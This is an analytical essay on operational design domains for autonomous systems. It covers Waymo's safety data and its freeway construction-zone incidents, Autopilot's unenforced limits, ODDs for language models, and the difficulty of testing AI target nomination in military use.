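Waymo produced these figures, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, and it raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would fall to about 74%, which is still large.

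The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

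Both comparisons suggest that the cars are safer than human drivers in the places studied. But Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and includes little or no snow, so the 82% doesn't measure how the cars compare with people in those conditions.

### Floods, construction zones and the freeway ban

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and slowed down, but drove on despite the danger. That day, Waymo narrowed the domain while it developed a permanent fix, changing its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. Waymo described this to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a recall report covering 3,791 vehicles, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

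Freeway construction proved harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 times that spring when cars entered construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

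Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software from 16 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports both events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, along with Waymo's statement that the first caused no collisions or injuries.

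California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter adds that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel and carries passengers on ordinary streets.

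Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Part of the problem was that the written domain included all freeways and didn't mention construction. By the ISO standard's logic, a broad attribute includes everything below it, so the cars were inside their ODD the whole time. A monitor that checked road type, speed, weather and position against the document would have found nothing wrong. The same applies to the police on Interstate 280. Hawkins cites a proposed checklist for ODDs that includes "rare but in-scope elements such as toll booths or police traffic stops", which a short list of road types leaves out.

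Adding "no construction zones" to the document would not have stopped the cars, because a car that can't recognise a construction zone can't tell that it has reached the boundary. The company can map planned closures, but if a crew closed a lane an hour ago, the car has to recognise the cones and signs, and the May incidents showed that it sometimes failed to. The DMV's ban covers all freeways, which makes it easier to enforce because a map shows which roads are freeways, but it also excludes many miles of freeway without any construction.

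If the other cause Waymo named in May was at work, the cars also responded wrongly to construction zones they had detected, because they gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Before freeways reopen to Waymo's cars, the DMV wants evidence that they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them properly. Once Waymo can show this, construction zones can be an ordinary part of the domain instead of places the cars must avoid.

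### Autopilot outside its stated conditions

Waymo owns its cars and can change the limits for all of them in a day, but a company that sells driver-assistance systems leaves much of the enforcement to its customers. Most of these are SAE Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. The IIHS warns that drivers' attention flags because supervising such systems is monotonous, and that many drivers trust them too much.

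Tesla's manuals described Autopilot's steering feature as intended for controlled-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In March 2019, a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, engaged Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic. Neither he nor the system braked for a truck that was crossing the road, and about ten seconds after he engaged Autopilot, the car drove under the truck's trailer, killing him.

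The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on automation. It found that Tesla contributed to the crash by failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The board had recommended such limits to Tesla and other manufacturers in 2017. Tesla argued that an ODD limit doesn't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

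This argument has some merit because a driver can often judge a road better than a map can. But relying on the driver makes them both the monitor and the fallback, and both fail when the driver stops paying attention. A restriction based on the type of road would still have worked at Delray Beach.

NHTSA, which can order recalls, investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and checks on the driver, including extra checks away from controlled-access highways. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall was adequate, partly because cars with the update were still crashing.

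NHTSA's findings are mainly evidence about failed supervision, not about the ODD, because they include crashes on the highways for which Tesla intended the system. They also can't be compared with Waymo's crash rates, because they count crashes without the miles driven. But the Autopilot record does show that when a stated domain isn't effectively enforced, keeping the system inside it depends on every driver reading, remembering and obeying the limits.

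### What changes in war

An enemy will look for conditions in which a detector fails and create them on purpose, unlike construction crews, whose cones confuse Waymo's cars only by accident. Smoke, netting and decoys are cheap, and jamming satellite navigation can leave an ODD monitor without the position data it checks. Dario and colleagues also mention adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered in ways people can't see to mislead a model. A monitor that measures brightness or checks altitude is unlikely to detect them.

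An enemy can also exploit the monitor without fooling the model. In the landing study, moderate blur made the unfamiliar-input monitor reject every image, including the 58% that the network got right. If smoke had a similar effect on the vehicle detector's monitor, an enemy could shut the detector down whenever it wanted to move its trucks. Loosening the monitor would keep the detector running but let more errors through, so the setting depends on whether the army fears shutdowns or errors more.

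Stopping is the usual fallback for self-driving cars, but it can cause problems of its own. San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars might block streets and trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review, but asked Waymo to explain how it would protect riders during major disruptions.

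In combat, a system that stops when it meets unfamiliar conditions can get people killed. A driverless supply truck that parks when its sensors meet unfamiliar smoke may be stopping in an ambush. A ship's missile defence system that shuts down because an incoming missile looks unfamiliar may let it hit the ship. Handing over to a person may not help either, because the missile could arrive before anyone has understood the situation, and an uncrewed aircraft whose radio link is jammed has nobody to hand over to. Holding fire is a much better default for a weapon that is looking for targets to attack, since it usually means only a missed opportunity. Even then, troops relying on the strike may die without it. The fallback therefore has to be chosen and tested for each use, like the tolerable error rate.

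Waymo's gradual expansion of its domain also depended on finding out quickly when something went wrong. Within days, the company could review what its cars had done, and police, passengers and other drivers could report what they saw. Armies can also field a system in stages, but they will often learn less from each one. If the detector misses a truck under netting, nobody may ever find out, and after a strike on the wrong vehicle, the people who know what it was may be dead or on the other side of the front line.

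## Can a general-purpose model have an operational design domain?

No single ODD can cover everything a general-purpose model does, but developers can write one for a particular use, such as summarising intelligence reports for an analyst. They can fairly easily state the task and restrict what the model may do. Finding out which inputs within the permitted use will cause errors is much harder, and the supplier may replace the model before the testers have finished.

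The vehicle detector has one task, finding vehicles in overhead pictures. Its engineers could list ground cover, light and four other conditions because they knew roughly what affects a camera. A language model accepts any text for any purpose. Testers can measure a report's length, language or number of sources, but they have little reason to expect these to affect the model as snow affects a camera. Small differences in wording may matter more. If a report's author could have chosen between two equivalent phrases in each of 20 places, the report has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible versions with the same meaning.

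The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026. Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The agency wrote that the range for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The Department of Defense's 2025 test guidebook leaves generative AI to a future edition.

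### Khlaaf's five categories

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a stated use, because the probability and severity of a hazard both depend on what people do with the output. An invented drug dose is harmless in a novel but may be fatal on a hospital ward. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would likewise require a separate assessment for each intended use of a model. She also warns against calling a model safe because it does what its makers intended, since the intended behaviour may be harmful.

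Her ODD has five categories, each with subcategories that an organisation can extend:

- application: the field of use, such as health, law, or security and defence
- users and agents: everyone involved, including the people the data describe, with nine possible roles for a "human in the loop"
- vector: the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the model or the interface
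- protected characteristics: race, language, disability and others
- assets: what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or equipment

Assessors choose an application and a part of the system to review. They then work through the combinations of the other categories, including those that don't look risky, and enter each hazard they find as a row in a table. Each row gets a risk index, which combines a number for severity (1 is catastrophic) with a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf adapted this index from MIL-STD-882E. The assessors propose mitigations, recalculate the index and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

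Here is how one row might look for a model that summarises intelligence reports:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | system design: model training |
| Hazard | the summary turns a tentative claim into a definite one |
| Trigger | a report says a lorry "may" be carrying rockets, citing one unconfirmed source |
| Application | security and defence |
| Users and agents | the analyst (end user); the lorry's driver (data subject) |
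| Vector | input data; trained model |
| Protected characteristics | language, if the error is more common in translated reports |
| Assets | data: the accuracy of the intelligence record |
| Potential effects | a commander treats the claim as confirmed, and people die |
| Risk index | 1 (catastrophic), letter unknown |
| Mitigation | show the original sentence beside each claim, and require the analyst to read it |
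| Risk index after mitigation | 1, letter unknown |

From the row, testers know to look for uncertain claims and translated reports. But the row is more useful for finding hazards than for setting a boundary that a monitor could check. Only some of its entries limit the model's use, while the vector and the assets describe where harm starts and what it damages. Protected characteristics can work as operating conditions. In one of Khlaaf's rows, for example, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on skin tones that are underrepresented in its training data, much as the desert model might miss trucks in snow.

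The main gap is the missing letter, which stands for likelihood. It can make the difference between a medium and a high risk, but Khlaaf's paper doesn't cover how to estimate it. Engineers can't calculate likelihood from a model's design, so they would have to measure it. To rate this hazard below high risk, testers would have to check about 3,000 independent uncertain claims against the original report and find no errors.

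### Errors within a permitted use

Suppose the army limits the summariser to English reports of under 2,000 words. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which deals with automatic checks on models' reasoning, recommends that developers set limits of this type by declaring an ODD in advance as a test on the input, which a program can apply before the model runs. One of its examples is an equation solver restricted to polynomials of degree 4 or lower. General formulas exist for solving all such equations, so the restriction is also relevant to whether the solver will succeed. No comparable theory connects the length of a report to the accuracy of its summary.

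A language model's errors can be scattered even on very simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the logic. The study used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, on every one of four tries at the same question, and on every one of 16 tries across a family, four for each question.

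| Model | Single try | All 4 tries at one question | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, although each could solve at least one question in every family. Whether the strictest measure matters depends on the use. An analyst who needs one summary cares about accuracy on a single try. But a summariser that handles 50 reports a day and gets each one right 98% of the time has only a 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% chance of a day without an error.

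Repeated tries at one question tended to give the same result. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors had been independent between tries, it would have got all 16 answers right 0.956¹⁶ = 49% of the time, not the measured 80.5%. Repeating a question therefore adds less evidence than asking a new one. The variants were much closer to independent trials. Four unrelated questions, each with a 93.8% chance of four right answers, would all succeed 77.4% of the time, about three points below the measured 80.5%.

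A failure on one wording was thus a poor guide to the others. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on exactly one question. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but few failed the other three. A tester who had tried only those three would have put the whole family inside the performance envelope. By Wiesbrock's rule for splitting classes, even four questions with the same logic are too broad a class.

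An expert who limited a model's domain by excluding the tasks that looked hard would often exclude the wrong ones. Across 19 types of question, those that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

These scores are not everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test. Misread images also caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure, so a text summariser might be considerably more consistent than the table suggests. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, but Kelly and colleagues did not test whether they would also get the variants right.

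### Limiting what the model can do

Several proposals from 2026 focus less on describing the inputs and more on restricting what the system can do. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks issue a "profile" for every AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) they use. Each profile states how independently the agent works, its ODD, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it. The ODD covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. They list 52 possible use cases in finance and expect the list to grow.

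The actions fall into 12 classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading a record to moving money and creating further agents. A bank can enforce these limits without predicting the model's errors, because an agent with no payment credentials can't send money however badly it misreads a request. The army could give its summariser read-only access to reports and no way to send messages. This would contain many failures, but not the one in the hazard table, where the summariser does only what it is allowed to do and a person acts on its summary.

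The human check has to catch that failure. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how people actually supervise it. If the logs show that staff approve everything immediately, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They also propose inserting wrong but harmless suggestions, and intercepting them before they take effect, to measure how many the reviewers catch. The army could test its analysts in the same way to measure the mitigation that has no figure in Khlaaf's table. The scheme is still a working draft, so there is no record yet of how well it works in banks.

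Health regulators already classify software by its use. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI note-takers for doctors, reports that software summarising a consultation for the clinician to review is not a medical device in Great Britain. Australia's device rules exclude a tool that only transcribes the conversation but cover one that adds a diagnosis the clinician never stated. The same language model could power all three tools. NHS England requires organisations that adopt such a tool to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, which is the kind of number an ODD needs.

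### Why updates void the evidence

A performance map describes one configuration of a system. Hsu and colleagues count the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the access rights and the operating environment as parts of an AI agent, and changing any of these can produce a different system. A system may also contain several models. Doctorina, a clinical product that *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared with doctors, used four OpenAI models for seven functions, including questioning the patient, translating and writing the final recommendation.

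The vehicle detector also needs a new map after retraining, but the army can usually decide when to retrain it. Suppliers of language models release new versions to all their customers at once, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule makes it policy to replace models quickly.

A more capable version of a model can be worse at a particular job. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive models the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query. GPT-4o mini's grades matched those of human assessors 55.8% of the time, while those of its successor, GPT-5 mini, matched 35.6% of the time. With a different set of instructions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A developer could not have predicted either result from knowing that the new model was better in general.

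An update can also introduce new errors while improving average performance. When Yu and colleagues switched to the next version of Gemini Flash-Lite, overall agreement improved, but the new version misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the old one had judged correctly. If those cases all involved translated reports, for example, the update would have removed a condition from the performance envelope. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether the models' confidence and several measures of how far two versions differed could predict which correct answers an update would break. The best predictor varied with the task and the update. They studied fairly small open models, so larger ones may behave differently.

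Changes to other parts matter for similar reasons. A rewritten prompt may make the summaries shorter and drop the word "unconfirmed", and a new data source may bring in reports of a kind nobody tested. The model itself may also change while its name stays the same. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed the model without announcing it, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to stay on a specific model version wherever the supplier allows it, so that they control when to update.

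### Which retests software can do

Retesting everything by hand after each change would be hopeless. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures, which runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or the main document collection changes. For the summariser, software could do only some of the work:

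| Check after an update | Can software do it alone? |
|---|---|
| every name, date and number in the summary also appears in the report | yes |
| the summariser still can't open files outside its permissions | yes |
| earlier mistakes have not returned | yes, on stored reports |
| "may" has not become "is" | partly, if experts have marked the uncertain claims |
| the summary leaves out nothing important | no, experts have to read both texts |
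| analysts notice when a summary is wrong | no, this takes a trial with analysts |
| the model copes with reports from a new region | only after people have collected and labelled some |

Developers increasingly use a second language model instead of experts to rate text, which is fast but changes the ground truth. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that when one model replaced a panel of experts in rating clinical texts, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of comparisons. The judge also changes when its supplier updates it, and grading was the task on which GPT-5 mini did worse than its predecessor. An army that uses a model as a judge should therefore keep using the same version and regularly compare its ratings with those of analysts.

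### The case for judging general competence

Some people doubt that narrow domains suit these models. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" similar to how doctors are evaluated. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use. A medical licence doesn't list every kind of patient a doctor may see, because examiners expect competence on the cases they tested to carry over to others.

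There is a good argument for treating language models this way. The desert detector was never trained on snow, whereas a large language model has learned from text on almost every subject, so an unfamiliar report may differ much less from its training data. A narrow ODD can also exclude work the model would do well. If the army had tested its summariser only on English reports, the ODD would exclude French ones, even if the model reads French perfectly well. The newest models are also more consistent. On the strictest measure in Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%, while Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

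The comparison with doctors has limits, however. Senior doctors have a fair idea of which cases a junior will find difficult, but the models' errors did not follow human difficulty. Hospitals also restrict which procedures each doctor may perform. The FDA itself still distinguishes between uses. It has raised the possibility of developers submitting a file on a general model for device makers to draw on, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical rules, similarly proposes treating the model as an "ingredient" with its own safety measure, which is not evidence about any product made from it. The models' scores ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%, so such a measure could at least help developers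 rule out a poor model.

To support the broader view, testers would have to predict a model's performance on tasks they had not yet tried. They might measure the summariser on 40 types of report, publish the error rates they expect on ten more, and then test those ten. If the predictions held for the worst types as well as the average, and still held after updates, the army could reasonably let the model summarise untested types of report. Kelly and colleagues found that the 12 best models' scores on the original questions and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 points, which is somewhat encouraging about averages but much less so about individual inputs. General competence may therefore be enough for a user who can accept a known average error rate, such as an analyst sorting a backlog, but not for one who has to rule out a particular mistake.

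## How does nominating a target differ from identifying an object?

A model can correctly identify an object as a truck, but an officer would still be wrong to nominate it for attack if the truck belongs to a bakery. Nominations are much harder to test than labels because several assumptions behind the ODD method do not hold for them.

### The six phases of US joint targeting

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the public doctrine on how US forces choose targets, divides that work into six phases, some of which can overlap. In the table's example, a commander wants to reduce enemy shelling.

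| Phase | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander states the aims, priorities and limits | cut the supply of shells to the enemy's guns |
| 2. Target development | Staff study the enemy's systems, then propose, check and rank targets | trucks that carry shells from a depot |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians | a small missile, to spare a nearby house |
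| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander approves, changes or rejects the list, and planners assign forces | an armed drone gets the task |
| 5. Planning and execution | Units plan the attack, confirm that the target is still valid and carry it out | the crew check the road before firing |
| 6. Combat assessment | Staff judge the damage and whether the attack achieved its purpose | they check whether the shelling has eased |

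Nomination happens mainly in phase 2. Staff open a file on a possible target and collect intelligence until the target meets the standard for a candidate. Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate to check that staff have understood what it is and does. Vetting is optional because vetting everything would overload the agencies, and the commander does not have to follow their assessment. Staff next validate the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when forces may fight. Units nominate validated targets for attack in a given period, and the commander approves a single ranked list. A separate no-strike list contains protected places such as hospitals and embassies.

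A truck that a drone happens to spot goes through a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The crew confirm what the truck is and where it is in the "fix" step, and staff validate it at the start of the "target" step. In practice the work overlaps, since a crew may propose a possible target before they are sure what it is. But identification requires only evidence of what the object is and where, sometimes including a friend-or-foe signal, while nomination requires a case for attacking it.

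Software can make the difference between identifying an object and nominating a target easy to miss. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, vision models in the Pentagon's Maven Smart System put a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select it, compare the available weapons and order a strike in the same interface.

### What the label "truck" leaves out

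Suppose a model labels an ordinary truck outside a warehouse at the edge of a town. An officer must answer several more questions before deciding whether to nominate the truck as a target.

| Question | What could settle it | Does the picture show it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | its shape and size | usually |
| Whose is it? | markings, its route, intercepted messages | sometimes |
| What is it used for? | its cargo and earlier journeys | rarely |
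| Who is nearby? | other views, knowledge of the area | only people in the open |
| Is striking it lawful? | all the answers above, and the law | no |
| Does striking it serve the commander's aim? | the plan, and the enemy's other supplies | no |

If a truck carries shells one day and flour the next, a model that labels it "truck" is correct on both days, but the case for attacking it is much weaker on the second. Under the law of war, a normally civilian object becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even then, the civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to that advantage.

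The last question depends on things far from the truck. If a railway also supplies the guns, destroying one truck may change nothing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that a target's real importance lies in its relationship to other targets, and that removing one from a list can make the rest ineffective.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that separates military uses of AI by function, treats nominating targets as far more fraught than processing intelligence because of the possible consequences. Nomination is also difficult to test, which is another reason to treat the two separately.

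### No agreed correct answer

The ODD method assumes that testers can score each output against ground truth. Some questions in a nomination have a correct answer, such as whether the truck was carrying shells. Others depend on judgements about which people disagree even when they have all the facts.

The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to wage war as possible military objectives, although the treaty definition doesn't mention them explicitly. Allies also disagree about dual-use objects, which serve both soldiers and civilians. In a reservation printed in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, Germany called the passage on dual-use facilities "not legally correct". German and American lawyers could therefore label the same fuel depot differently.

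If two experts disagree about 20 cases in 100, a model that always matches the first expert will score 100% by the first expert's labels and 80% by the second's. Using a commander's past approvals as ground truth would give a single score, but that score would measure how well the model imitates the commander.

Testers would also have to choose whether to mark a nomination by the facts or by whether the decision was reasonable. The US Department of Defense accepts that commanders may act on good-faith assessments of the information available at the time, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). An officer who nominated the truck on strong evidence of shells may have decided reasonably even if it held flour.

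It is even harder to tell whether a strike served the commander's aim, because staff can see what happened after they destroyed the truck but not what would have happened if they had left it alone.

### Conditions no sensor can see

To keep a model inside its ODD, a person or a component must be able to determine whether each operating condition holds. Snow is visible, but a building's present use may not be. A school can become a military objective if enemy troops move in, and may stop being one if they leave, but it can look the same from above in both cases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly distinguish a target's physical characteristics, which the senses or sensors can generally detect, from its function, which is often hard to discern.

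In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they believed it was a military procurement office. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, told Congress that satellite images had shown no flags, seals or clear markings (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). A model that labelled the object "building" would have identified it correctly, even though it was the wrong target.

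Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes the features that make someone a lawful target, such as membership of the enemy's armed forces, from proxy features that tend to accompany them. People rely on proxies when they can't observe the defining features directly. A uniform is usually a good proxy. When fighters don't wear uniforms, only weak proxies are available, such as frequent changes of phone, and a system can combine these into a score. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten proxies is a lawful target 90% of the time, and a person who shows nine is a lawful target perhaps 80% of the time.

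Testers could write an ODD in terms of such proxies, but the link between a proxy and the truth can change without any visible sign. Wolf describes a system whose training data come from a place where most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The system may learn to use ethnicity as a proxy for being a target. It would then flag more civilians as targets in a region where they also belong to the first group, even though its inputs may look similar to its training data.

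### Orders change the correct answer

A new order can make labels for nomination out of date overnight, but testers can keep using old labels for identification because a picture of a truck still shows a truck. The Hill reported that in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed a directive that eased limits on US airstrikes and raids abroad and broadened the range of people forces could target beyond the senior leaders of terrorist organisations. The correct label for a lower-ranking member under policy could have changed from "no" to "yes" even though nothing about that person had changed.

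Legal guidance also changes. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the manual to describe a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Testers who had labelled doubtful cases under the old text would have had to review those labels.

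Whether an object is a target can also change during a campaign. An army may want to destroy a bridge in the first week to stop enemy reinforcements, but keep it intact in the third week so that its own tanks can cross.

Engineers could treat the current orders as one more operating condition, alongside light and ground cover. But while testers can collect examples of snow in advance because it returns every winter, a new order may have no precedent, and the ODD would exclude it until someone had written and labelled new cases.

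### Feedback comes mainly from the targets people strike

Developers of a vehicle detector can count the trucks it missed by examining the pictures in which it found nothing. In war, staff have little time to look for vehicles that nobody nominated. Combat assessment, the last phase of the targeting cycle, deals with the results of attacks.

Suppose a system examines 1,000 vehicles and nominates 80. If soldiers later inspect those 80 and find that 60 were valid targets, precision was 75%. The other 920 might include 40 valid targets or 400, which would make the detection rate 60% or 13%. The soldiers couldn't tell which from inspecting the 80. To find out, they would have to investigate a random sample of the 920, using drones and analysts that commanders want elsewhere.

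Even when forces strike a vehicle, the first assessment mainly confirms that the weapon hit and estimates the damage. If a truck burns, the damage report can record a success whether the truck was carrying shells or flour.

If a reviewer rejects a valid target, the records will show a false alarm, and probably nobody will check. Retraining the system on these records will teach it to propose what reviewers tend to approve, and so to repeat their mistakes. The ODD method relies on test results and service records to correct the performance map, but for target nomination the records leave out many of the errors.

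### The harm of an error varies

The admission rule described earlier compares a model's error rate with one tolerable rate for each use. Suppose two systems each make 300 nominations. One wrongly nominates three empty sheds, and the other wrongly nominates three occupied buses. Both have an error rate of 1%, but no commander would consider them equally safe.

Testers could set a stricter limit for places with more people nearby. This would help, but a street that was empty when staff nominated the truck may fill up when a school lets out. The acceptable risk also depends on the target and the campaign. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a commander who accepts more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly during a major operation. In a limited operation, the same commander might spend more time reducing the danger to civilians.

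Armed forces have tried to put numbers on such decisions. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, criticises the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a preset number of expected civilian casualties, as an example of how numbers can overshadow humanitarian concerns. HCSS fears that AI will make this worse by adding speed and an illusion of precision. Under US doctrine, staff estimate the civilian casualties a strike may cause, but the decision to authorise it must not rest "solely" on a "mechanistic or numeric process".

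### Fighters can change their habits

An enemy can hide trucks from a detector with smoke or netting, but it is often easier to hide what people are doing. In September 2003, a US aircraft killed eight fighters outside a village in Afghanistan. Intelligence then indicated that fighters in the area had instructions to split into teams of two to five to avoid presenting a large target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cite this as evidence that the operation worked. Splitting up would also have made the fighters harder to nominate as targets, because a group of three is much less distinctive from the air than a group of 25.

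Civilians who share a suspicious habit with fighters have no reason to drop it, since they don't know it matters. Suppose a system flags 100 people, of whom 99 are fighters and one is a civilian. If 90 of the fighters learn which habit gave them away and drop it, the system will flag nine fighters and the same civilian. Its precision falls from 99% to 90%, even though the model and the terrain haven't changed.

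The army might respond by loosening the criteria. Wolf considers a list of features that only half of all targets show in full. Accepting people who show most of the features finds more targets, but it also flags more civilians. Tests measure how well a model performs against the enemy's habits at the time, and using the model gives the enemy a reason to change those habits.

### Five judgements, each right 95% of the time

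Once the model has labelled the truck, five judgements remain: its owner, its use, the people nearby, the law and the commander's aim. If each judgement is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right

0.95⁵ = 77% of the time.

Out of 1,000 nominations, about 226 would contain at least one error. Some of these errors would lead staff to drop a valid target, and others to attack something they should have left alone. Getting all five judgements right 95% of the time would require each one to be right about 99% of the time.

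The errors are rarely independent, because later judgements use earlier ones. If each of the five judgements is right 95% of the time, all five would be right 75% of the time if errors never occurred together, and 95% of the time if they always did. But in the second case, whenever one judgement is wrong, the others are wrong too, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

In a hypothetical case, staff will treat a civilian truck as a lawful target only if they misjudge its owner, its use and its legal status. If each mistake has an independent 5% chance, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. But a lawyer who works from an officer's file will usually repeat any errors in it. If the legal judgement adds no protection, the chance rises to 1 in 400. If the officer also inferred the truck's use from its supposed owner, it rises to 1 in 20.

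People made this kind of mistake in Belgrade without any AI. An intelligence officer had the street address of the procurement office but no coordinates, so he estimated its position with a land navigation method that gives only approximate results. The real office was about 300 metres from the building he picked. The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings, and nobody asked how he had found the location. Military reviewers checked the coordinates against a database, but an analyst had entered the same information there, which Tenet called a "circular process". Staff also looked for protected buildings nearby and found none, because every database that listed the embassy still placed it at its old address, some four miles away. Tenet explained that the databases were meant to catalogue targets, not places to avoid.

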